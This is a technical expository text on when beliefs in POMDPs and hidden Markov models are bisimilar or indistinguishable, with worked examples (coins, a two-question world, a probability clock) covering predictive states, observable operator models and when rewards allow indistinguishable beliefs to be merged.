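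Beliefs with equal sequence probabilities are strongly bisimilar, and strongly bisimilar beliefs are also weakly bisimilar. But weakly bisimilar beliefs can give the same sequence different probabilities. In a relabelled version of a published counterexample, a machine shows a letter and then a number, which it repeats forever. From state s it shows A then 1, or B then 2, with probability 1/2 each. From s' it shows A then 2, or B then 1, also with probability 1/2 each. Both states show each letter with probability 1/2, and both are equally likely to lead to a belief under which the next number is certain to be 1 or one under which it is certain to be 2. They are therefore weakly bisimilar, but the sequence "A, 1" has probability 1/2 from s and 0 from s'.

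Castro and colleagues also state that strongly bisimilar beliefs always have equal sequence probabilities. This can fail when there are rewards, because their formula for the probability of a sequence multiplies the probability of the reward by that of the observation, as if the two were independent. Suppose one belief is an even mixture of a state that gives 0 and then a red light and a state that gives 1 and then a green light. The other belief is the same except that the colours are swapped. Nothing differs after the light. The two beliefs have the same reward probabilities, the same light probabilities and the same updated beliefs, so they are strongly bisimilar. But a reward of 0 together with a red light has probability 1/2 under the first belief and 0 under the second.

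Treating the reward as part of the observation fixes this, because the agent then also updates on the reward. Castro, Precup and Panangaden define POMDPs this way in *On Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), a talk on agents with many sensors.

| What a sequence records | Relation to bisimulation |
|---|---|
| Rewards and exact states | Equal sequence probabilities imply bisimilar states, but not the reverse |
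| Rewards and groups of states with equal rewards | Bisimilar states have equal sequence probabilities, but not the reverse |
| Rewards and fully refined groups | The two coincide |
| Rewards and observations, weak belief bisimulation | Equal sequence probabilities imply bisimilar beliefs, but not the reverse |
| Rewards and observations, strong belief bisimulation | The two coincide if the agent also updates on its rewards |

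### Why labels close the gap

Without rewards, the strong definition is ordinary bisimulation on the observation-labelled belief MDP. Two beliefs are bisimilar if, for every action, observation and class of beliefs, they have the same probability of moving into that class with that observation. Let b_ao be the Bayes update of b after action a and observation o. Since a and o can lead from b only to b_ao, the probability of entering a class with label o is P(o | b, a) if the class contains b_ao and zero otherwise. So b and c are bisimilar exactly when, for every action, each observation has the same probability from both and each possible observation takes them to bisimilar beliefs.

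Bisimilar beliefs are indistinguishable, by induction on the length of the test. The empty test has probability 1 from every belief. For a longer test that begins with a and o and continues with t,

P(aot | b) = P(o | b, a) × P(t | b_ao).

If b and c are bisimilar, the first factor is the same for both. If it is zero, the test has probability zero from both. Otherwise b_ao and c_ao are bisimilar, so by the induction hypothesis the shorter test t has the same probability from both.

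Conversely, indistinguishable beliefs are bisimilar. To show this, we can group all beliefs that are indistinguishable from one another. Two beliefs b and c in the same group agree on all one-step tests, so each observation has the same probability under both. If o is possible after action a, then b_ao and c_ao are also in the same group, because indistinguishable beliefs remain indistinguishable after a Bayesian update on the same action and observation. The grouping is therefore a bisimulation.

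The proof relies on the fact that the action and observation determine the next belief. They do not determine the next hidden state, so the two boxes of coins can be indistinguishable without being bisimilar as states. Castro and colleagues explain their result for strong bisimulation in the same way, and note that the corresponding fact for deterministic automata was already well known.

A system can also attach the observation to the belief instead of the transition. In Kori and Watanabe's belief system, every belief puts all its probability on states that share one observation. Two beliefs in the same class must then have the same observation, so the probability of entering a class already includes the probability of its observation, and the earlier argument still holds.

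### Must the model copy the world?

The choice of definition matters in a debate within predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by reducing errors in predicting its sensory input. Supporters of the theory describe both the brain's model and the environment as POMDPs without rewards, but they disagree about how similar the two must be.

One view is that the model reproduces the structure of the environment. Some supporters argue that reducing prediction error makes the brain's internal states mirror the states outside it. The philosopher Andy Clark defends the opposing view, that an agent needs only an "action-oriented" model, which can leave out most of the world's structure if it predicts what matters for acting. Several simulation studies support this view. In *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*, Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai aim to make part of it precise.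 They propose comparing the model and the environment by their outputs over time, and they try three definitions of equivalence.

### Two models side by side

All three definitions compare a state or belief in one POMDP with a state or belief in another. To do this, one places the two models side by side as a single POMDP, as in the comparison of two tiger problems, so that the classes of a bisimulation can contain states from both. Baltieri and colleagues note that comparing two separate systems is equivalent to comparing states within this combined system.

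Suppose the environment holds a fair single-use coin, so its states are "fair" and "spent". The agent's model has three states: a coin that always gives 0, a coin that always gives 1, and "spent". Placed side by side, they give five states:

| Test | Fair (world) | Spent (world) | Always 0 (model) | Always 1 (model) | Spent (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss, see 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
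| Toss, see 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss, see a blank | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the entry for the world's fair coin is the average of the entries for the model's two fixed coins. Longer tests add no information, because each coin can be tossed only once. So an agent that starts with an even mixture of the fixed coins assigns the correct probability to everything this environment can produce. Its predictions remain correct after every observation, because Bayes' rule keeps indistinguishable beliefs indistinguishable.

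This match depends on where each model starts. The same agent could believe that the coin gives 0 with probability 0.7, but no belief about the world's two states implies that probability. Two models are fully interchangeable only if every belief in each is indistinguishable from some belief in the other.

### Three attempts at a definition

Baltieri and colleagues first define equivalence as bisimulation of hidden states. A state of the environment matches a state of the model if both give the same observation probabilities and have the same chances of entering each class of matching states. They reject this definition as too strict, because an action-oriented model need not reproduce the environment's states. The coin example supports their objection. The two spent states match, but the world's fair coin matches neither of the model's coins, even though the agent's predictions are perfect.

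Baltieri and colleagues then compare the belief MDPs of the two systems. Belief MDPs have no outputs, so all beliefs count as equivalent, and the authors call this condition too loose. The condition adapts the belief bisimulation of Castro and colleagues, among others, but omits the requirements on rewards and observations that keep the original from being trivial.

Their third definition, which they favour, applies bisimulation to the lifted POMDPs, whose distributions move forward by the dynamics alone. Two distributions w and w' are equivalent if they satisfy two conditions:

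- Every observation has the same probability from w as from w'.
- For every action a, the distributions w T_a and w' T_a are again equivalent.

They intend this to describe a successful predictive agent, whose model gives the same probabilities as the environment for what the agent will sense, whatever the hidden states of either. They leave aside how the agent learns its model and chooses its actions, and describe only the end point at which model and environment already agree.

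### What the favoured definition merges

Two distributions w and w' are equivalent under this definition exactly when, for every sequence of actions, they give the same probability to each observation at each future time. If w and w' are equivalent, applying the two conditions repeatedly shows that w T_a₁ ⋯ T_a_k and w' T_a₁ ⋯ T_a_k are also equivalent for any actions a₁, …, a_k, and so give each observation the same probability. Conversely, grouping together all distributions that agree in this way satisfies both conditions. The definition does not compare the joint probabilities of observations at different times.

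The lasting coins fit the assumptions of Baltieri and colleagues exactly, since the current state gives the observation and the coin never changes. The even mixture of the two fixed coins and certainty that the coin is fair both give a 1 with probability 1/2, and the dynamics leave both beliefs unchanged. Both conditions therefore hold, so the two beliefs are equivalent under the definition, although they give different probabilities for the results of two tosses.

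Suppose the environment contains a coin that is fixed one way or the other, and the brain's model contains only a fair coin. The model passes the test but predicts poorly. After ten 1s, it still gives the next 1 a probability of 1/2, when a 1 is certain. Baltieri and colleagues measure prediction error by free energy, which for an agent with exact inference equals the negative logarithm of the probability that its model gives to the whole sequence of observations. For ten 1s, this is 10 bits under the fair-coin model and 1 bit under a model that contains both fixed coins. So a model can meet their condition without coming close to minimising free energy, the quantity the condition is meant to represent.

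The lifted definition errs only by merging beliefs that can be told apart. It never separates indistinguishable beliefs, because they agree on all observation sequences and therefore on each single observation. It also gives the right answer when later observations add nothing to earlier ones, as with the single-use coins. It is fine enough for an observer who can make only one observation per run, at a time of their choosing.

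In their 2011 talk, Castro and colleagues distinguish the observations that an agent uses to update its belief from those that it wants to predict. An agent that predicts all its observations but updates on none has the equivalence of the lifted POMDP. They report that strong belief bisimulation, which they now call deterministic, coincides with equality of sequence probabilities whenever the predicted observations include those used for updating. The lasting coins show that this cannot hold for the true probabilities of sequences when the agent updates on less than it predicts. It does hold if each sequence's probability is the product of the agent's own step-by-step predictions, and it also holds for the true probabilities when the agent updates on everything it predicts.

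### What survives the correction

Replacing the two lifted POMDPs with two observation-labelled belief MDPs corrects this. By the proof above, bisimulation between these MDPs is the same as indistinguishability, and it requires neither rewards nor a shared set of hidden states.

The main conclusion of Baltieri and colleagues then still holds. A model need not copy the structure of its environment to predict it perfectly, as the single-use coins show. A model can also be simpler than its environment. For example, a model with one state that beeps with probability 0.3 at every step is indistinguishable from the two rooms with the sensor on the door. Their reasons for rejecting the other two definitions also hold, and they are right to compare distributions instead of hidden states.

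Their claim that two systems meeting the lifted conditions are "functionally equivalent" is wrong, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a perfect model. They are therefore a weaker justification for simplifying, since a model that discards the memory linking one observation to the next can still meet them. In the coin example, such a model discards the fact that the same coin is still there at the next toss. A perfect model need not represent that fact in the way the environment does, but it has to reproduce the fact's effect on sequences.

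The table shows how each definition treats three pairs of beliefs. In the letters-and-numbers example, the two beliefs are certainty that the state is s and certainty that it is s'.

| Definition | Single-use coins: fixed mixture and fair | Lasting coins: fixed mixture and fair | Letters and numbers: s and s' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability on each class of bisimilar hidden states | Separate | Separate | Separate |
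| Belief MDP with no outputs | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Lifted POMDP | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Weak belief bisimulation | Equivalent | Separate | Equivalent |
| Observation-labelled belief MDP | Equivalent | Separate | Separate |
| What experiments can show | Equivalent | Separate | Separate |

### Distribution bisimulation

Baltieri and colleagues place their favoured definition in a family called distribution bisimulation. They say the distributions in this family need not follow Bayes' rule, but the definition in one of the papers they cite for it, by Hermanns and colleagues, does condition on the label performed. In that paper, a system moves between distributions by performing a label. To find the new distribution, one keeps only the states that can perform the label, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and then applies the transition. If the labels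 are observations, this is a Bayes update. Two distributions are bisimilar if every set of labels has the same total probability under both and every move from one has a matching move from the other.

In a system where each label allows only one move, this relation is the same as indistinguishability, and their algorithm is the procedure that finds a basis of the test vectors. The lasting coins count as different once the state includes the result of the toss.

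Their treatment of POMDPs differs from indistinguishability, however, because their labels include the observation but not the action, so a move from one belief may match a move from another that uses a different action. Suppose a hidden switch determines which of two levers rings a bell. Pulling the left lever in one switch position has the same effect as pulling the right lever in the other, so the two positions are bisimilar under their definition, but an agent can tell them apart by pulling the left lever once. Matching different actions also makes the calculation harder. Their algorithm takes exponential time, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time one exists. The procedure for indistinguishable beliefs matches each action only with itself and takes polynomial time.

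*Distribution-based bisimulation for labelled Markov processes* (2017) skips the rescaling by using "subdistributions", whose total may be less than 1. The total that remains after a sequence of labels is the probability of that sequence. The paper also gives a small logic whose basic statements have the form "the total, now or after certain labels, is at least q". Two subdistributions are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same statements. If each label is a pair of an action and an observation, the basic statements are lower bounds on the probabilities of tests.

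Other variants differ in how they handle actions that some states do not allow. Feng and Zhang (2013), in *When Equivalence and Bisimulation Join Forces in Probabilistic Automata*, define their relation for automata in which every state allows every action, then extend it to other automata by adding a dead state. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) proves that two of the rival definitions coincide when every state allows every action. A POMDP allows every action in every state, so this difference does not arise.

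### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model has no actions, so the current belief and the observation determine the next belief. So if a definition of bisimulation requires equal observation probabilities and equivalent updated beliefs, two beliefs are bisimilar exactly when they give every observation sequence the same probability. Jansen, Nielson and Zhang introduced a belief bisimulation for these models in 2012, with an algorithm to compute it. Hermanns and colleagues present their algorithm as an extension of this work to systems with choices.

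"Bisimulation" can mean either a relation on distributions or the older relation on hidden states. In *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, Zubia and Jansen (2026) distinguish the two, noting that a relation on distributions due to Doyen and colleagues coincides with output equivalence, meaning that two models give every sequence of observations the same probability. They ask when unlimited data from a hidden Markov model would be enough to recover the model, and one version of their question requires recovery only up to bisimulation. Under Doyen and colleagues' relation, the answer would always be yes, since any two models that produce the same data would be bisimilar. The question is nontrivial only for the relation on hidden states, which can distinguish between models that produce the same data. Zubia and Jansen prove that an algorithm can answer this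 version for any given model, using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

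## The space of beliefs after indistinguishable ones are merged

An agent that only wants to predict its observations can treat indistinguishable beliefs as a single state. Merging them gives a smaller space in which any two points can be told apart by some experiment. This space sometimes belongs to a smaller POMDP, but in other cases no POMDP with fewer hidden states gives the same predictions. Some processes have a small merged space even though no finite POMDP can produce them.

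### Flattening the simplex

The beliefs over n hidden states form a simplex, which for four states is a tetrahedron. The corners of the simplex are the beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state, and every belief is a unique mixture of the corners.

Let U be the matrix whose columns are the r independent test vectors that the basis procedure finds, with the all-ones vector first. The row vector x = bU lists the probabilities of those r tests from belief b. Two beliefs give the same x exactly when they are indistinguishable, so x can serve as the coordinates of the merged state.

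The map from b to x is linear. It flattens the simplex along the null directions and maps a mixture of beliefs to the same mixture of merged states. Each corner of the simplex maps to a row of U, so the merged space is the set of all mixtures of these n rows. It is therefore a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and its dimension is r − 1.

The agent can update x without using b, because each product M_ao v is a linear combination of the listed vectors. This means M_ao U = U W_ao for some r × r matrix W_ao. After action a and observation o, the new merged state is x W_ao divided by its first entry.

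For the single-use coins, the chances of seeing a 0 and of seeing a 1 on the next toss determine the merged state. The always-0 coin is at (1, 0), the always-1 coin at (0, 1), the spent coin at (0, 0) and the fair coin at (1/2, 1/2). The tetrahedron of beliefs becomes a triangle, with the fair coin at the midpoint of the side between the always-0 and always-1 coins.

The fair coin is therefore redundant as a hidden state. Wherever the original POMDP gives the agent a fair coin, a smaller POMDP can give it one of the two fixed coins at random, and no experiment can detect the change. The same replacement removes any hidden state whose merged point is a mixture of the other states' merged points.

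### Two questions, of which the agent can ask one

Suppose the hidden state fixes the answers, 0 or 1, to two questions. The agent can ask either question, but after one answer the process moves to a spent state, where every question gets a blank. The unspent states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the answer to the first question and the second digit is the answer to the second.

Over these four states, the test "ask the first question, get 1" has the vector (0, 0, 1, 1), and "ask the second question, get 1" has (0, 1, 0, 1). Both are orthogonal to (1, −1, −1, 1), as is the all-ones vector, so moving probability along this direction changes no prediction. The belief (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), under which the answers always agree, is therefore indistinguishable from (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), under which they always differ. Under both beliefs, whichever question the agent asks, the answer is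 1 with probability 1/2.

The merged state of an unspent world is a pair of numbers, the chance of a 1 on the first question and the chance of a 1 on the second. The four hidden states sit at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the merged space is a square. (With the spent state included, it is a pyramid on a square base.)

Each point inside the square is a mixture of the corners in more than one way, so the square is not a simplex. The centre, for example, is an even mixture of either pair of opposite corners. At the point (0.7, 0.6), the probability that both answers are 1 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. A merged state determines the belief only on the edges of the square. The two environments in Armstrong's example, one with independent outcomes and one with matched outcomes, are both at the centre.

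If the agent could ask both questions in turn, the test "get 1, then get 1" would have the vector (0, 0, 0, 1), which is not orthogonal to the null direction. Any two different beliefs about the answers would then be distinguishable, and the square would become a tetrahedron again.

The merged space has one fewer dimension, but no POMDP with fewer hidden states has the same range of beliefs. The belief at one corner predicts a 1 with certainty whichever question the agent asks, so every hidden state to which it gives any probability must make the same prediction. The same is true of the other three corners and the spent state. These five predictions are all different, so any POMDP that covers them needs at least five hidden states, as many as the original has.

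### Instrumental states

The merged states so far came from a particular POMDP. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) defines them without one. An "instrumental state" is a complete description of what the agent would observe under any course of action, and nothing else. Kosoy introduced these states so that a reward could depend on them instead of on labels in a model.

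The construction fixes finite sets of actions and observations and builds up one step at a time. With no steps left there is nothing to predict, so there is only one instrumental state. An instrumental state for n + 1 steps lists, for every action and every observation o, the pair

(λ_o v_o, λ_o),

where λ_o is the probability of o after that action and v_o is the n-step instrumental state that would follow. For each action, the numbers λ_o must sum to 1.

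Storing λ_o v_o instead of v_o ensures that two states cannot differ only in what would follow an impossible observation, since λ_o = 0 makes the pair (0, 0) whatever v_o might have been. It also lets us compute an even mixture of two instrumental states by averaging their pairs, because dividing the first entry of the average by the second weights the two follow-up states as Bayes' rule requires.

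Kosoy proves that the definition has two desirable properties. First, if two n-step instrumental states give every history the same probability under every deterministic policy, they are the same point, so different points are always distinguishable. Second, a weighted average of two instrumental states behaves exactly like a lottery between them. If someone tossed a coin biased according to the weights, set the world to one of the two states based on the result, and hid the result from the agent, the averaged state would give the correct probabilities for the agent's observations under any policy.

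With two actions and two observations, the one-step instrumental states form a square, the same one as in the two-question example. The spaces for longer horizons grow quickly:

| Steps | Dimension | Corners | Corners of a simplex of that dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 64 | 11 |
| 3 | 42 | 16,384 | 43 |

Each corner is a deterministic environment, which fixes the observation that would follow every sequence of actions. With only one action, the space is always a simplex, because the agent never has to give up one action to take another. Its corners are then the possible sequences of observations.

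Kosoy takes a limit over all horizons to cover an unlimited future. Dropping the last step of an (n + 1)-step instrumental state leaves an n-step one. An infinite instrumental state is a sequence of these states, one for each horizon, in which dropping the last step of any entry gives the entry before it. Both properties carry over to the limit. The resulting space is compact, so every infinite sequence of instrumental states has a subsequence along which the probability of each test converges.

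The space of instrumental states contains every stochastic environment with the given actions and observations. Each hidden state s of a POMDP has an instrumental state I(s), and a belief b has the instrumental state Σ_s b(s) I(s). Two beliefs, even from different POMDPs, are indistinguishable exactly when their instrumental states are equal. Merging the indistinguishable beliefs of a finite POMDP therefore gives a polytope in this space, so two models can be compared through their polytopes.

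### The machine of all processes

Jaeger (1997), in *Observable Operator Processes and Conditioned Continuation Representations*, had already represented the state of a process without actions by the probability distribution over its continuations, given a finite past.

Virgo reaches the same idea from the theory of unifilar machines, in which the current state, the input and the output determine the next state. When probabilities are discrete, there is a machine whose states are all the controlled stochastic processes, and every unifilar machine maps into it in exactly one way. If the inputs come before the outputs and both sets are finite, the states of this machine are Kosoy's infinite instrumental states. Virgo also derives the lottery property from the general structure, as a map that sends each probability distribution over processes to the process with their average behaviour.

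Getting from hidden states to merged states therefore takes two stages. The first is the belief construction, which Virgo proves is the most general way to track a hidden state. Any unifilar machine whose states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about the hidden state maps into the belief machine, with one map for each interpretation. In the tiger problem, for example, the running count of "left" reports minus "right" reports is such a machine, and its map sends a count of 2 to the belief (0.97, 0.03). The second stage maps each belief to the process it predicts, which merges beliefs that predict the same process. Kori and Watanabe generalise only the first stage, so their belief system can still contain indistinguishable beliefs.

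The machine of all processes may not exist when inputs are continuous. Virgo's counterexample takes real numbers as inputs and outputs 0 or 1. A memoryless machine of this type is a measurable function from the real numbers to probabilities, and no measurable space contains all such functions in the required way. Virgo conjectures that this problem does not arise when the set of inputs is finite or countable, even if outputs are continuous.

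### Predictive states

An instrumental state specifies infinitely many test probabilities, but for a given finite POMDP a few of them are enough to identify it. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed replacing the belief with a predictive state, which is a vector of the probabilities of a fixed set of tests, chosen so that they determine the probability of every other test. In the linear version, each test t has a weight vector m_t, and its probability after history h is p(h) m_t, where p(h) is the predictive state after h.

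Littman and colleagues choose the tests by a search like the basis procedure, keeping a test only if its vector is linearly independent of those already kept. The search therefore keeps at most n tests when there are n hidden states, and each test is at most n steps long.

The agent updates the probability of each chosen test q after action a and observation o by the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

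P(q | hao) = P(aoq | h) / P(ao | h).

Both terms on the right are probabilities of tests, so each is a weighted sum of the entries in the current list. The weights stay the same throughout, and the agent does not need a belief about hidden states.

Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one step left or right with equal probability, and a move past either end leaves it where it is. "Reset" sends it to the far right. Every observation is 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the system was already at the far right. Let p_k be the probability that a reset gives 1 after k floats. If the system starts at the far right, p₀ to p₄ are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375.

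After one float, the new p₀ is the old p₁, the new p₁ is the old p₂, and so on. Only the last number needs a calculation, which Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, give in full:

new p₄ = 0.0625 p₀ − 0.0625 p₁ − 0.75 p₂ + 0.75 p₃ + p₄.

From the starting values this gives 0.3125. Two of the weights are negative, so they cannot be transition probabilities between hidden states.

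An agent that knows the system started at the far right can use two tests instead of five, because p₀ and p₁ together identify its place in the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on. The update is then non-linear. Singh and colleagues also describe a register of k bits in which only the leftmost bit is visible, and the agent can rotate the register either way or flip the visible bit. A POMDP needs 2^k hidden states and a linear predictive state needs 2^k tests, but k + 1 tests are enough if the update can be non-linear. These savings depend on the starting point. In the five-position example, all beliefs are distinguishable and form a four-dimensional space, so two test probabilities cannot separate them all.

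Predictive states and instrumental states describe the same points. A predictive state gives coordinates that work for one system and depend on the choice of tests. An instrumental state needs no such choice and allows comparisons between systems, but an agent could not store one in full. In both cases only some values are possible. In the two-question world, for example, a list that gave the answer 1 to the first question a probability of 1.2 would not correspond to any point.

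### Observable operator models

Littman and colleagues built on Jaeger's observable operator models, which do for processes without actions what linear predictive states do for POMDPs. Such a model has a starting vector w₀ and a matrix τ_o for each observation. The probability of seeing o₁, then o₂, and so on up to o_k is the sum of the entries of

τ_{o_k} ⋯ τ_{o₂} τ_{o₁} w₀.

Any hidden Markov model has this form if we take τ_o to be the transpose of its joint kernel. An observable operator model may also have negative entries, as long as no sequence has a negative probability.

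Jaeger developed the models in the late 1990s, but *Spectral dimensionality reduction for HMMs* (2012) traces the operators back to Schützenberger in 1961, Carlyle and Paz in 1971 and Fliess in 1974. Control theorists studied the same construction as the "quasi-realization" problem.

Singh and colleagues prove that without actions, observable operator models with k dimensions and linear predictive states with k tests can describe exactly the same processes. With actions, the two can differ. In one form of Jaeger's controlled version, the state vector consists of test probabilities, but all the tests must share one sequence of actions. Singh and colleagues construct a four-state POMDP that no model of this form can represent. The two-question world has the same difficulty, because asking the first question reveals nothing about the answer to the second, and after one question the agent can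 only get blanks. The restriction applies only to this form, and *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) notes that Jaeger's controlled models as a whole are strictly more general than POMDPs.

That paper uses operators of this kind for learning. It assumes that the hidden states' observation distributions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many observations as hidden states. The distribution of a single observation then determines the belief, and the operators can be written in terms of actions and observations alone. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) describes this approach as a standard tool for learning POMDPs from limited data and extends it to systems whose hidden memory is quantum.

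### Three numbers and no finite hidden-state model

Every finite POMDP has a finite predictive state, but the converse is false. Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, gave the standard counterexample, the "probability clock", which produces two symbols, a and b. According to Jaeger (2012), *An improved probability clock*, the operator for a rotates a three-dimensional vector around an axis, and the operator for b returns it to the starting vector. The probability of b therefore rises and falls as the number of a's since the last b increases.

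*Learning Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2017) gives a later version, due to Zhao and Jaeger, that can be run by hand. Its state is a vector (x, y) of length 1, which starts at (1, 0). At each step, with probability 0.64x², the process produces b and the vector returns to (1, 0). Otherwise the process produces a, and x shrinks to 0.6x. The vector then turns by 0.6 radians and is rescaled to length 1.

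| Number of a's since the last b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next symbol is b | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The rise and fall continues as long as no b appears, with a period of about 5.7 symbols. The period is irrational, so the sequence never repeats exactly.

The probability of every test is a constant plus a linear function of X = x² − y² and Y = 2xy. For example, the probability of a b is 0.32(1 + X). Three test probabilities are therefore enough to predict all the others, and the merged state is a point (X, Y) on a circle of radius 1.

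No finite set of hidden states can produce this process. As the run of a's grows, (X, Y) visits infinitely many points on the circle and comes arbitrarily close to every point on it. Points outside the circle are not possible states, because each would give a negative probability to some run of a's followed by a b. The possible states in this plane therefore form a disc. Suppose a POMDP with finitely many hidden states produced the process. Its merged space would be a polytope, and the part in this plane would be a polygon inside the disc. Such a polygon can touch the circle only at its finitely many corners, so it cannot contain the infinitely many points on the circle that (X, Y) visits.

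Jaeger's own argument, which *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) explains, uses eigenvalues. The operators of a hidden Markov model have no negative entries, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem the largest eigenvalue of each is real. In a finite hidden Markov model, the chance of a b after a long run of a's must therefore settle to either a fixed value or a cycle whose length is a whole number. The clock's chance never settles in this way, so no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce it, but a quantum model with two hidden states reproduces it exactly.

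### How far minimal models are unique

If negative weights are allowed, the process has a smallest linear model, which is unique up to an invertible change of coordinates. Singh and colleagues write the process as an infinite table with a row for each history, a column for each test, and the probability of the test given the history in each cell. The rank of this table is the number of tests that a linear predictive state needs. For a POMDP with n hidden states, the rank is at most n, because the table is a matrix of beliefs with n columns multiplied by a matrix of test vectors with n rows. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, note that there are infinitely many suitable sets of tests, all of the same size.

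The rank can be smaller than the number of independent test vectors, because some beliefs may be unreachable. An agent that always starts with a fair single-use coin can only be at "fair" or "spent", so it needs two numbers instead of three. In *Minimisation in Logical Form*, Bezhanishvili, Kozen and colleagues (2020) define a minimal automaton as one that is both reachable and observable: the start leads to every part of it, and no two of its states behave alike. Merging indistinguishable beliefs ensures only that the result is observable.

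Bezhanishvili and colleagues also describe an earlier method, which some of them developed, that finds the merged space without comparing states. It works on the "dual" side, taking the smallest collection of properties that tests can detect and that is closed under the dynamics, then converting it back into a space of states. For a POMDP, the linear version is the basis procedure. The earlier work treated beliefs as points in a topological space and used all continuous functions on it, but Bezhanishvili and colleagues now think a duality for convex sets would suit beliefs better. That fits the geometry here, since merging preserves mixtures.

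Their automaton for beliefs moves to a definite next state for each input letter. To be correct for a POMDP, each letter must be an action-observation pair, because with actions alone the automaton is the lifted POMDP. Panangaden's *The Duality of State and Observation* presents a related method that swaps the roles of states and observations. Swapping them twice gives a minimal version of the original system, and the method extends to POMDPs.

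Automata with arbitrary weights can also be minimised in polynomial time. Kiefer and Wachter (2014), in *Stability and Complexity of Minimising Probabilistic Automata*, give an algorithm that does this with guaranteed bounds on rounding error. They treat minimisation as a separate problem when the weights must be probabilities.

The geometry shows why finding a smaller POMDP is a separate problem. A smaller POMDP with the same range of beliefs corresponds to a polytope that has fewer corners, contains the merged space, and consists entirely of possible processes. Suppose that in the two-question world each answer is correct with probability only 0.6. The four merged points move in to (0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6). The square they form fits inside the triangle with corners (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), and every point in that triangle is a possible pair of chances.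 Three unspent hidden states can therefore replace four. With perfectly accurate answers, the square already covers every possible pair of chances, so no triangle of possible chances can contain it and all four states are needed.

The table below gives the size of each example. The last column is the number of hidden states in the smallest POMDP that has a matching belief for every belief in the original. For the clock, it is the number in the smallest POMDP that produces the same process.

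| World | Hidden states | Tests in a linear predictive state | Fewest hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a beeping door | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-use coins | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Two questions, accurate answers | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Two questions, answers 60% accurate | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Float and reset | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability clock | No finite number | 3 | No finite number |

Even when a smallest POMDP exists, it may not be unique. Suppose that a light first shows red or green with equal probability, and the agent then gets a single-use coin that gives 0 with probability 0.3 after red and 0.7 after green. In one model, the agent gets a coin that gives 0 with probability 0.3 after red, and a coin that gives 0 with probability 0.7 after green. In another, the agent gets an always-0 coin with probability 0.3 after red and 0.7 after green, and an always-1 coin otherwise. Both models have four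 hidden states, counting the start and the spent coin, and no model of this process can have fewer. They make identical predictions, but relabelling the states of one does not give the other. Any two coins would work, as long as one gives 0 with probability at most 0.3 and the other with probability at least 0.7.

Requiring the model to be unifilar restores uniqueness. The first model is unifilar, since the light determines the coin, and the second is not. For processes without actions whose statistics stay the same over time, Travers and Crutchfield (2018), in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines*, study the smallest unifilar model, the ε-machine, whose states are classes of infinite pasts that give the same probabilities to every future. They prove that a finite, connected unifilar model whose states are all distinguishable is the ε-machine of the process it generates, so two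 such models of the same process can differ only in the names of their states.

The unique unifilar model can be much larger than one that is not unifilar. Travers and Crutchfield describe processes whose permitted sequences can be represented by a finite graph but whose ε-machines have infinitely many states, or even a continuum of them. The probability clock's unifilar model needs a separate state for each possible number of a's since the last b, although three numbers are enough to predict its behavior.

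## Rewards that depend on what cannot be observed

An agent that only predicts its observations can merge indistinguishable beliefs without making its predictions worse. To pursue a goal, it also needs to know its expected rewards. In the standard model the agent receives rewards without observing them, so two beliefs can give the same predictions for every possible observation but different expected rewards.

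### When merging is safe

Write r_a for the reward vector of action a, the column whose entry for state s is R(s, a). An agent that takes a at belief b expects a reward of b r_a. As before, V is the span of the test vectors. The criterion is as follows:

Indistinguishable beliefs have the same expected reward at every step, under every policy, exactly when each r_a is a linear combination of test vectors.

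Suppose first that every r_a is in V, and let b and b' be indistinguishable. Under a policy π, the reward for taking a right after history h contributes

c_π(h) π(a | h) × b M_h r_a

to the expected total, where M_h is the product of the joint kernels along h and π(a | h) is the policy's chance of choosing a. Multiplying a vector in V by a joint kernel gives another vector in V, so M_h r_a is in V. The difference b − b' is orthogonal to V, so b M_h r_a = b' M_h r_a. The policy's own factors do not depend on the belief. Adding up the actions and the histories of a given length gives the same expected reward at that step from both beliefs.

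Now suppose some r_a lies outside V. Then some vector δ is orthogonal to V but has δ r_a ≠ 0. The all-ones vector is in V, so the entries of δ sum to zero, and we can scale δ so that its positive entries sum to 1 and its negative entries to −1. The positive entries form one belief, and the negative entries with their signs reversed form another. These two beliefs are indistinguishable, but the expected immediate reward of action a differs between them.

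The criterion also holds for discounted totals, because later rewards cannot always cancel a difference in the first reward. Indistinguishable beliefs remain indistinguishable after one action and observation. So if the totals were equal for all pairs of indistinguishable beliefs under all policies, the discounted rewards after the first step would also be equal, and therefore so would the first rewards.

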